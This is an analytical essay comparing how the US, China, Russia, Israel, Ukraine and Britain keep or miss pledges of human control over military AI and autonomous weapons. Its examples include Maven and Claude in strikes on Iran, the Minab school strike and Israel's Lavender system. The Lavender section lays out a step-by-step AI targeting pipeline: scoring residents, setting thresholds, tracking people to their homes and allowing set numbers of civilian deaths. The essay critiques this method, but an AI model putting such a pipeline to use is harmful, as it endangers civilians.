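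The Pentagon has a reasonable case that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its armed forces fight, and a commander would not want a company to withdraw a tool mid-war. But the department already had wide discretion under its own policy, which the Congressional Research Service has noted does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic's contract terms were one of the few limits the Pentagon could not change on its own.

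The United States never promised to accept limits set by companies, so this dispute does not reveal a gap between its pledge and its conduct. It does show how much the pledge depends on internal policy. With the supplier's restrictions gone, the only remaining limits are the law and the department's own interpretation of "appropriate" judgment.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is reorganising how it manages uncrewed weapons. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that by the start of July 2026 Hegseth had ordered the creation of a post to manage uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the services' scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters.

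Vincent (2026) obtained the timetable that leaders of the Autonomous Warfare Command project issued on 30 November, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The leaders plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but they wrote that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. They described the mission as building many affordable uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap weapons.

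None of this contradicts an American pledge. The United States has never promised to forgo autonomous weapons, and many of the new drones may have human pilots. The command will still put pressure on the review process, because it has one year to get started and its leaders judge success by speed, quantity and cost. Every new weapon that selects its own targets should receive two senior approvals unless it is exempt or receives a waiver. If the Pentagon continues to keep its reviews secret, outsiders will not know whether the command followed that rule.

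### Maven in the war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gave the clearest view so far of how American forces use AI. Their main AI tool was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting-support software, built under a Pentagon contract that Air Force Times valued at $1.3 billion. Senior officials have publicly confirmed its use in Iran.

Project Maven began in 2017 as software to sort drone footage. It now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. As Klare describes it, commanders can ask the software for lists of targets by type, such as missile batteries or radar stations, ranked by importance. For each target, Maven identifies the unit best placed to strike and proposes a route of attack and munitions. The commander chooses by clicking on a screen.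 After the strike, the system can process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Claude became part of this system in late 2024.

*Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government disclosed in court that it had also used Grok, Elon Musk's model, in strikes on Iran. The federal lawsuit was about one of Musk's data centres, not targeting, so the public learned of this largely by accident.

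*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

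The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds. Officers could have spent longer on each target, because many people work in parallel and planners had probably approved some targets before the war, but the pace still makes careful review harder. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' windows for checking targets were "exceedingly small". Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House warned that human approval could become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output.

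Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, so Maven, as software that only recommends targets, appears to fall outside it. A missile that flies to a target an operator has picked is at most semi-autonomous, so it does not need senior review either. The directive's strictest safeguards therefore do not apply, even if software did most of the work of finding and ranking the target. The Political Declaration is broader, and its measures, including training against overreliance on a system's output, apply to military AI generally.

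### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from 156 to at least 175, and most of the dead were children. The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guards naval base on the same block, but by 2026 the school had existed for several years and had its own website.

Anonymous officials have told several news organisations that the United States carried out the strike. In March, Turse (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Report* that a military inquiry pointed to an American "targeting error". The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from video, human rights reports and interviews, and an American official told its reporters that the military had almost immediate evidence that the school had been hit. American responsibility is well documented, although the government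 has not accepted it and Trump at one point blamed Iran.

The cause of the error is less certain. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". According to Klare's summary, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that American intelligence maps did not show the school and that the site ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

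An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and written a note, but the people planning the strike never saw it because the computer systems involved did not exchange data, according to The Decoder's later article *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relied on Los Angeles Times reporting. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* noted that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. An analyst comparing them with older images could have spotted the change, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

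In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review of the strike listed three factors: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on the AI system Maven. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) gave a similar account, citing old satellite images and AI-assisted targeting. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

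These accounts may be compatible. If an old database listed the building as military, Maven could have displayed and ranked it as designed, and Palantir's statement would be true. Officers could still have relied too much on the result. The claim that AI contributed nevertheless belongs in the lowest grade of evidence, alleged and disputed, because it depends on anonymous descriptions of a document the public cannot read. Such errors also happened before AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

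As of 26 November, the Pentagon had published no findings on the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and that investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike. Citing CNN, the newspaper also reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, cites an October Bloomberg report that senior officials intended to withhold the investigation's findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

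If the press reports are right, the United States formally complied with its pledge at Minab, because a person approved the target, but nobody examined it closely enough to notice a school. Its conduct would come closer to contradicting the Political Declaration if the review showed that the Pentagon had not trained the officers involved to question the software, since the declaration calls for that training.

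### Testing the government's reply

American officials answer that people make the decisions and that the armed forces obey the law of war. Cooper said in March that AI tools helped "our leaders" to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The White House has maintained that all 13,000 targets were legitimate. The legal commitment predates this administration. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, promised in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* to develop and employ all weapons "in a responsible and lawful manner".

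The reply may well be true, though incomplete. No public evidence shows Maven launching a strike without human approval, and the law of war does not forbid officers to use software. A mistaken attack on a school does not automatically break that law either. Its legality depends largely on whether the attackers took feasible precautions, given the information they could obtain. The school's website, the satellite images and the analyst's 2019 note suggest that they could have obtained better information.

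To test the claim about Minab, an outsider would need to know who entered the target, when an analyst last confirmed what the building was, and whether Maven or a person put it on the list for 28 February. The outsider would also need to know what the approving officer saw on the screen, how long the officer looked at it, and whether a lawyer took part. On 12 March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon about Maven's role.

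One strike cannot show how human review worked across the campaign. To judge that, an outsider would need the number of targets Maven proposed, the number officers rejected, and the time and staff available for checking. A rejection rate close to zero would suggest that approval had become a formality, unless analysts had already removed the doubtful targets. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". An outsider would therefore also need assessments of damage and civilian deaths.

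Testing compliance with Directive 3000.09 would require much less disclosure. The Pentagon could publish how many weapons it reviews, rejects and exempts by waiver each year without naming them.

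## China and Russia: a narrow definition and an open refusal

China has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons at various times since 2016, while Russia has argued against one. Neither has endorsed the American Political Declaration on military AI, so the papers they wrote for the UN are the clearest record of their positions.

### What China proposed to ban

In December 2016 China told the CCW's parties that it supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons "to fill the legal gap". Its next paper, in April 2018, left out this support, but a few days later, on 13 April, its delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) traced these changes and concluded that Beijing wanted to keep its options open.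 The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed the announcement and added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which grew from 22 to 26 that week.

The delegation stressed that the ban would be "limited to use only", so China could go on developing, building and stockpiling the weapons. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which China has cited as a model, does not prohibit development either, though it bans transfer as well as use.

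The 2018 paper also listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon. China repeated them in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), this time as the features of an "unacceptable" weapon:

- lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill
- autonomy: there is no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task"
- impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started
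- indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets"
- evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected

China proposed a legal ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics". The weapons it considers "acceptable" may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must comply with the laws of war. Each country would decide how to regulate them.

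The 2022 version moved China slightly closer to the supporters of a treaty. Under the 2018 list, a weapon that lacked even one of the listed features was not a lethal autonomous weapon. In 2022 China accepted that such a weapon could still be autonomous and need regulation. However, the paper has no rule for weapons that fall outside its two categories, "unacceptable" and "acceptable". A missile that picks out warships by itself and cannot be recalled is not "unacceptable", because it does not kill indiscriminately, but it is not "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it.

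China gave several reasons for its narrow definition. Much of the technology also has civilian uses, and China expected a broader discussion to cause more disagreement and make a result less likely. It argued that autonomy at some stages of an attack does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, and that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology peacefully. It also saw possible humanitarian benefits in military AI, such as fewer military casualties and better protection for civilians. In the paper, China invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so it did not present the list as final.

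In a May 2024 submission to the UN General Assembly, China repeated its proposal and added that there was "considerable uncertainty" over whether existing law could meet the challenges of these weapons. It doubted, for example, that the weapons could tell targets apart or judge proportionality on a battlefield. On this point China is much closer to Austria than to Russia.

China's statements since then have been less specific. On 27 November 2025 the government published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), with a chapter on security governance in emerging fields. It contains no commitment to restrict any specific weapons system, according to Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025). In a CCW working paper dated the same day, China (2025) backed the expert group and called for consensus, but did not mention the five features.

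At the Review Conference in November 2026, China was among the states that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. It also includes an American statement that Presidents Xi and Trump had discussed that week the need for human control over autonomous weapons. Neither report indicates which weapons China would now agree to prohibit.

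### Testing the ban on a Chinese drone

Jiutian is a large uncrewed aircraft designed to carry and release a swarm of smaller drones. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) reports that Jiutian completed its first successful flight in December 2025. The flight does not show how the smaller drones would find their targets or whether pilots would control them.

Suppose that Jiutian's drones need no pilots, since the Chinese ban is then most likely to apply. The crew marks out an area, and Jiutian releases the armed drones over it. Software on each drone looks for military vehicles and attacks any it recognises. In one version the crew can call the drones back, and in the other it loses contact with them after release.

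| Feature | Crew can recall the drones | No contact after release |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Present | Present |
| Autonomy | Absent, because the crew can intervene | Arguable, because the crew still chose the area |
| Impossibility of termination | Absent | Present, unless a timer or similar device ends the attack |
| Indiscriminate killing | Absent, because the software looks for certain targets | Absent |
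| Evolution | Absent, because the software does not change in flight | Absent |

In the first version, the drones have one of the five features, and in the second they have at most three. The ban covers neither version, even though in both a machine selects the vehicles to destroy and the people inside them to kill.

Poor software would probably not bring the drones under the ban. A drone that mistook buses for army lorries would kill civilians, but it would still be looking for a particular kind of target. The ban would cover the drones only if an engineer made them attack regardless of target and let them learn behaviour that nobody expected. Few commanders would want such a weapon, because it could attack their own troops. The laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target, so the proposed ban would add very little.

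By contrast, the expert group's 2026 wording covers both versions, and if the United States built the same drones, Directive 3000.09 would normally require senior approval.

The Chinese armed forces have also used a broader definition than the country's diplomats. Kania quotes a 2011 military dictionary that defines an AI weapon as one that can automatically "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets". Such a weapon would fall outside the ban because it tells targets apart, and the diplomats' list covers only weapons that kill regardless of their target.

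This gap, like the one Britain created in 2017, comes from a narrow definition. Someone who read in 2018 that China wanted to ban "killer robots" would probably have expected the ban to cover a drone that hunts vehicles by itself.

### What the Chinese armed forces display and buy

On the day the delegation called for a ban, the Chinese air force released details of a competition to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. In 2024 China presented a robot dog carrying a machine gun. Creutz writes that this raised the question of whether China's actions matched its statements. Official displays like these confirm that the equipment exists and that the armed forces are interested in it. They do not show how much it does by itself, since a soldier with a remote control could steer the robot dog and fire its gun. Creutz also reports that some experts say China is developing autonomous weapons four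 or five times faster than the United States. There is no agreed way to measure that, and the claim belongs in the lowest grade of evidence.

Purchasing notices show more about everyday uses. Researchers at Georgetown University found 343 AI-related equipment contracts among the purchases that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published for 2020. The equipment included uncrewed vehicles and software for analysing intelligence, predicting when machines need repair and running simulations. These purchases count as officially confirmed because the buyers announced them. However, a contract does not prove that the product worked or reached combat units, and public notices omit secret purchases.

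China's armed forces have also taken an interest in commercial language models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama, a freely downloadable model from the American company Meta, to answer military questions. The researchers described the experiment in a published paper, so it is well established, but there was no sign that troops were using the result. A year later Reuters reported that several military tenders had mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The tenders are evidence of demand, but they do not show what the software would do or whether anyone delivered it.

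China's proposed ban would not cover any of this software, even if officers used it to choose targets, because the ban concerns weapons that carry a lethal payload. China's reasoning about such software is also inconsistent. In the 2022 paper, China described the "killing chain" as running from observation to action, yet it gave reconnaissance drones as an example of autonomy outside that chain, even though a drone that finds a target is carrying out the first step, observation.

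The initiative that President Xi launched in October 2023 is a better standard for judging China's conduct. It calls on all countries, especially major powers, to ensure that military AI "is always under human control". That principle applies to China's own forces now and does not depend on the five features. A swarm that nobody could recall would be hard to reconcile with this principle, although China could argue that choosing the area and the type of target is a form of control. No public evidence shows that China has fielded such a swarm.

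China may keep its weapons under control for reasons unrelated to its pledges. In 2018, Kania thought it unlikely that the military would use fully autonomous weapons, because its commanders value centralised control and hesitate to give even their own officers much freedom. The technology was far less capable then, but the Communist Party still demands political control over the armed forces. If Chinese officers do supervise their drones closely, this preference for central control explains it at least as well as any paper submitted in Geneva.

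### Russia's case against new rules

Russia set out its position most fully in a submission to the UN General Assembly in May 2024. It began by welcoming the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, which it had voted against. It then argued that existing law is enough, as it did again in Geneva in September 2026, and called even non-binding "rules of conduct" premature. Creutz reports that later in 2024 a Russian delegate told the General Assembly's First Committee that Russia opposed "any artificial prohibitions" on developing or using such weapons.

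Russia's first argument is that autonomous weapons can perform better than a human operator, hit military targets more precisely and reduce the risk to civilians. It lists operators' mistakes, their mental and physical state, and their "moral, religious or ethical beliefs" among the causes of harm that machines could avoid. Many supporters of a treaty hold nearly the opposite view of those beliefs, because a soldier's conscience may stop an unlawful attack.

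Russia wants each state to arrange human control for itself, and wrote that "direct control need not be the only option". A state could instead limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, or test the weapon thoroughly beforehand. Russia would also allow either a human operator or "an upper-level control system", which could be another machine, to intervene and switch a weapon off. It dismisses "meaningful human control", the phrase many treaty supporters use, as having no legal bearing and politicising the discussion.

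Russia considers it futile to develop a universal procedure for legal weapons reviews, because Article 36 leaves those reviews to each state. It would accept a voluntary exchange of good practice, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

Russia's definition is also narrow, though it has attracted less attention than China's. It would define these weapons as fully autonomous uncrewed systems "other than ammunition" that operate without any operator involvement. A drone that explodes on its target is arguably ammunition, so this exception could exclude many of the attack drones now flying over Ukraine. Russia needs the exception less than China needs the five features in its definition, because Russia does not propose to ban anything.

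In November 2026 Russia defended this position with procedure as well as argument. It blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering and not acting in good faith, Bot Mutiny reports. Their criticism was of Russia's conduct in the talks, where its substantive demands were the same as in 2024.

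### Russian drones in Ukraine

The best public evidence on Russian drones comes from the parts that Ukrainians recover. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the V2U, a one-way attack drone that Russian forces were using near Sumy in north-eastern Ukraine. The agency identified a Chinese-made circuit board connected to a Jetson Orin, a commercial computing module from the American company Nvidia that can run image-recognition software on board the drone. Investigators had earlier found an older Nvidia module in the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles before diving on its target.

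The agency also said that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. The computing module does not prove this inference, because the same hardware can do at least three jobs. It can help a drone navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. It can keep the drone on course towards a target that a pilot has already picked if jamming cuts the radio link in the last seconds. Or it can choose the target, which is the only one of the three jobs that would make the drone an autonomous weapon.

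There is good evidence that these drones carry powerful processors, because the physical parts can be examined. The claim that the V2U selects its own targets stays in the lowest grade, alleged and disputed, as long as it rests on one agency of a country at war with Russia. An examiner could strengthen the claim by recovering the drone's software and showing that it ranks objects and starts an attack without a command. A series of attacks on well-chosen targets with no radio traffic would also help, though pilots could have entered the targets before launch.

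Creutz finds it increasingly evident from the war in Ukraine that human oversight of some weapons is decreasing, but still unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon has killed anyone. Jamming gives both sides a strong reason to reduce oversight, because a drone that depends on its pilot becomes useless when the signal fails.

Even if the V2U does choose its own targets, Russia has not broken any promise not to use such weapons. It has called them lawful and useful, and has reserved the right to decide what human control means. A drone that nobody could switch off would come closest to contradicting Russia's stated position, because Russia wrote that the control loop should allow a person or a system to intervene. Even then, Russia could argue that limits on the drone's range and flight time are another form of control.

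### Why a small gap proves little

Russia's conduct on autonomous weapons largely matches its statements. It would rank well if governments were compared by how rarely they contradict themselves on the subject, although it has done as much as any state to prevent new limits. Such a ranking would measure consistency, which a government can achieve without promising anything.

Russia is a useful comparison because it shows roughly how an army behaves without a pledge of restraint. If a country that has made such a pledge fields similar weapons under similar supervision, the pledge has probably changed little. The comparison with China is imperfect, because Russia is fighting a large war under heavy jamming and China is not. If China uses autonomy with more restraint than Russia, the reason might be Russia's wartime needs rather than China's pledge.

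Because Russia refuses openly, other governments at least know what to expect. China's position earns it more credit abroad, and Creutz argues that it lets China appear responsible while investing heavily in autonomous warfare. But China's position also has diplomatic value that Russia's lacks. Other governments can press a state that accepts the idea of a ban to widen it, and China's reported willingness to accept a protocol in November left more room for an agreement than Russia's objection to the word "negotiate".

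Before counting gaps between pledges and conduct, an analyst should ask which weapons a government would have to give up to keep its word. China's proposed ban would not require it to give up any known weapon, and Russia has proposed no ban. The analyst will learn more by comparing both countries' weapons with texts they have accepted alongside other states. Under the 2019 principles, humans are responsible for every use of an autonomous weapon, so after an attack by a V2U or a drone launched from a Jiutian, each government should be able to name the officer who ordered it.

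## Israel, Ukraine, Britain and South Korea: what human control means in use

An officer's name on an attack order shows who is responsible, but not how much that officer knew or checked. Israel, Ukraine, Britain and South Korea all say, in different terms, that people remain in control of force.

- Israel's army says its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of the targets they identify.
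- Ukraine signed the REAIM principles in February 2026, under which humans remain responsible for AI-powered weapons.
- Britain's Ministry of Defence promised in 2022 "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.
- South Korea hosted the 2024 summit that produced the Blueprint for Action, under which responsibility "can never be transferred to machines".

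Only Israel's formula for human control describes a task that an observer could check an analyst is performing. The formulas of Ukraine, Britain and South Korea would fit almost any arrangement in which an officer decides to switch on a weapon.

### From surveillance data to target lists in Gaza

Before October 2023, Israeli intelligence used the term "human target" for a few dozen senior militants whom the army was prepared to kill at home, even with civilians nearby. For each one, an officer had to gather evidence of rank, find the home address and establish when the person was there. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October, the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. Intelligence staff could not do this work by hand for tens of thousands of people, so they relied on software.

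This account comes from Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers, whom Abraham did not name, described how they had used AI to generate targets during the war. The Lavender system marks people, and according to these officers it worked in the following steps:

1. Engineers gave the software data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It learned which characteristics they shared and looked for the same ones among Gaza's 2.3 million residents.
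2. It gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant.
3. Officers chose a threshold, and everyone above it became a potential target. At its peak the list held 37,000 people.
4. An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male.
5. A tracking tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerted the army when the person entered the family home.
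6. Aircraft bombed the house, usually at night. To kill one junior militant, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths. It preferred unguided bombs for these strikes because precise ones were expensive and in short supply.

Human Rights Watch (2024) identified the likely technique as positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers use it when they have examples of one group, here suspected militants, and a much larger number of people whose status is unknown. Because the training data includes no confirmed civilians, it cannot alone show how often the software mistakes a civilian for a militant, so someone has to check a sample of the results by hand.

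About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, the army let officers treat Lavender's output almost as an order, without looking at the underlying intelligence. Staff had first examined several hundred of its selections and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there. The real number is unknown, partly because officers kept moving the threshold. A senior officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", which added police officers and civil defence workers to the targets.

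The 20-second check looked only at whether the target was a man, so it could not have caught most of these errors. The people Lavender wrongly marked included relatives of militants, as well as residents who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. Any man among them would have passed. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could clear the whole list in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

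Some of the officers defended the method. One argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant. The senior officer trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This argument has some merit, because angry soldiers also make mistakes, and with a properly sampled error rate commanders at least know how many mistakes to expect. But the laws of war require an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. An average error rate for the list cannot resolve the doubt about one person on it, and the reported check did not address that doubt.

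The other main system, the Gospel, marks buildings as targets. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* drew on conversations with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said the system recommends, among other things, the homes of suspected militants. Target files contain an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. Under an order called "Collateral Damage 5", staff could act on every file with an estimate of five or fewer.

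A former officer said that a person reviews the Gospel's targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". A source from the division that prepares targets said its staff felt they were judged by how many they produced. That incentive would weaken human review even if each officer had several minutes per building, because rejecting a target lowers the count.

### What Israel confirms and what it denies

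In a reply to The Guardian, the IDF, Israel's armed forces, denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of confirmed militants whom the army could attack. The IDF said that analysts must verify independently that each target meets the legal definition, and that it assesses expected civilian harm for each target individually, not by category. This contradicts the officers' account of a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 deaths.

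Israeli officers had earlier given accounts much closer to Abraham's. In a February 2023 lecture, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said, adding that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or another based on the same technology. It is therefore hard to believe the army's claim that it has no system that tries to predict who is a militant.

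The army has been more open about the Gospel. In November 2023 its spokesperson said the system uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told an Israeli newspaper that the army had previously produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 its new machine produced 100 a day. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compared the army's account with the press reports, noted that the army does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

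The evidence therefore has different grades:

- Officially confirmed: the Gospel exists, and software greatly increased the number of targets.
- Documented by several independent sources: Israel has a tool that scores people by their resemblance to known militants. The evidence includes an officer's lecture, a book by Unit 8200's commander and the interviews.
- Alleged and disputed: the 20-second review, the 10 per cent error rate and the order to adopt Lavender's lists without checking them.

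Many publications have repeated the claims in the last group, but nearly all of these reports trace back to +972. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the sources' account. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the tools seemed to serve speed more than accuracy, but that nobody could fully check the claims without access to the army's systems. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools.

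Later work has added analysis and more witnesses, but little independent confirmation. In June 2026, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a study of Lavender, arguing that using such software leads to systematic violations of the laws of war. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they described Lavender as an early stage in the process leading to an attack, and Rehak cited journalists' investigations as his source on what data it uses. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that Lavender is so automated that operators can leave the decision to it, which limits the chance to contest that decision. This plausibly explains how approval becomes a formality, but it also relies on earlier reporting.

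The documentary *NAZA*, which premiered in Venice in September 2026, is based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Its title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) explain in *'NAZA'* that they had already published some of the testimonies in articles. Yuval Abraham also wrote the Lavender investigation, so the film adds witnesses but is not a second, independent investigation.

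One officer in the film knew in hundreds of cases that a family was at home, because a television was on or a baby was crying, and still cleared the bombing. If the account is true, the officer approved these attacks with the information that advocates of human control want people to have, rather than deferring blindly to a machine. A pledge of human control would not have prevented those strikes. They should be judged by the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive.

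In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that examining attacks one by one hides their combined effect. The army reported striking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. It could defend each strike separately, even though together they destroyed much of Gaza. Ben Daniel also argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI, but the evidence for that is weaker. In the first five days, half of the 2,687 targets were what +972's sources call "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings, and Lavender's lists received sweeping approval more than a week later. The government's willingness to bomb such buildings mattered at least as much as the software.

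Israel's reported conduct appears to satisfy one of its statements about human control but may contradict another. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) reports Israel's claim that a human operator must always approve lethal action. A 20-second glance formally satisfies that claim. Stop Killer Robots also accepts that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person decides separately on each strike. But the army also says that analysts examine every target independently. If they only confirmed that the target was male, the practice contradicts that statement.

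### Ukraine: when the link fails

In Ukraine, jamming is the main threat to human control. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, and enemy jammers often cut the radio link as the drone approaches its target. With terminal guidance, the drone can finish the attack without the link. The pilot marks an object on the screen, such as a lorry, and software on the drone stores the object's appearance, finds it in each new video frame and steers towards it.

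A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If soldiers surrender or a civilian car stops beside the target lorry in that time, the pilot can turn the drone away only if the link to it still works. Without the link, a pilot relying on terminal guidance has about as much control during those 18 seconds as an artillery crew has over a shell it has fired. Before the drone locks on to its target, the pilot usually has more control than an artillery crew does before firing, because the camera shows the target, whereas artillery crews often fire at targets they have never seen.

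The software also determines whether such a drone counts as an autonomous weapon. If it can follow only the object the pilot marked, a person has selected the target, and the weapon is semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms. If smoke or trees hide the marked lorry and the drone then looks for another vehicle and attacks it, the drone has selected a target itself. Under the expert group's 2026 wording, it would be an autonomous weapon even if this happened rarely.

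Terminal guidance brings a large military advantage. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent. A unit might then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Autonomy is not the only answer to jamming, because Ukraine also uses drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block, and the pilot can steer these until impact. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

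Terminal guidance is an established battlefield technology, but it is uncertain how many Ukrainian drones have it in late 2026, and the public figures do not show that most do. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million drones that year, so the kits would have equipped less than 1 per cent of them. The true share was higher, because Ukrainian companies also sell such equipment. By November 2026, AI-assisted weapons were in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

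There is much less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had carried out attacks on a small scale without human oversight. This is a manufacturer's claim about its own product, so it belongs in the lowest grade. Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons cause casualties every day in the war, but does not name a particular weapon. This is easier to accept if "autonomous weapons" includes drones that finish an attack on a target their pilot picked.

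Ukraine's government has supported international rules without committing to give up the technology. In September 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky told the General Assembly that the world needed "global rules" on AI in weapons and compared their urgency to that of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Earlier that month Ukraine had not joined the 42 states that said they were ready to negotiate on the draft elements. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, had told The New York Times in 2024 that Ukraine needed "maximum automation".

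These statements are compatible, because a country under attack may want a common rule but be unwilling to disarm alone. The evidence on terminal guidance shows no gap between pledge and conduct, because a pilot chooses the target and Ukraine has never promised to keep its drones connected until impact. A gap would arise if Ukraine's forces used drones that found their own targets and nobody took responsibility for the results.

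### Britain: detailed rules and a slow diplomacy

Under the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the required human involvement depends on the context. A person may supervise a weapon in real time or control it by setting limits beforehand, such as where it may search. An officer could therefore meet the standard without seeing the individual target, as under the Pentagon's directive.

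Britain has owned a missile that can work this way for two decades. In Brimstone's original mode, a crew sets a search area and the missile's radar looks for armoured vehicles there. If it finds none, the missile destroys itself. In Afghanistan, where civilians were often close by, British rules of engagement required a person to pick each target, so the air force bought a version that added laser guidance. The context changed the human's task, as it should under the later policy, and commanders demanded more human control than the weapon needed to function.

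In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a rulebook on making AI in defence dependable. It requires teams to assess the ethical risks of an AI project, assigns responsibility to named senior people and requires higher-level approval for riskier projects. It applies to AI across defence, and so to targeting-support software, which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 appears to leave out. Like the directive, it sets no minimum time for a person to examine a target.

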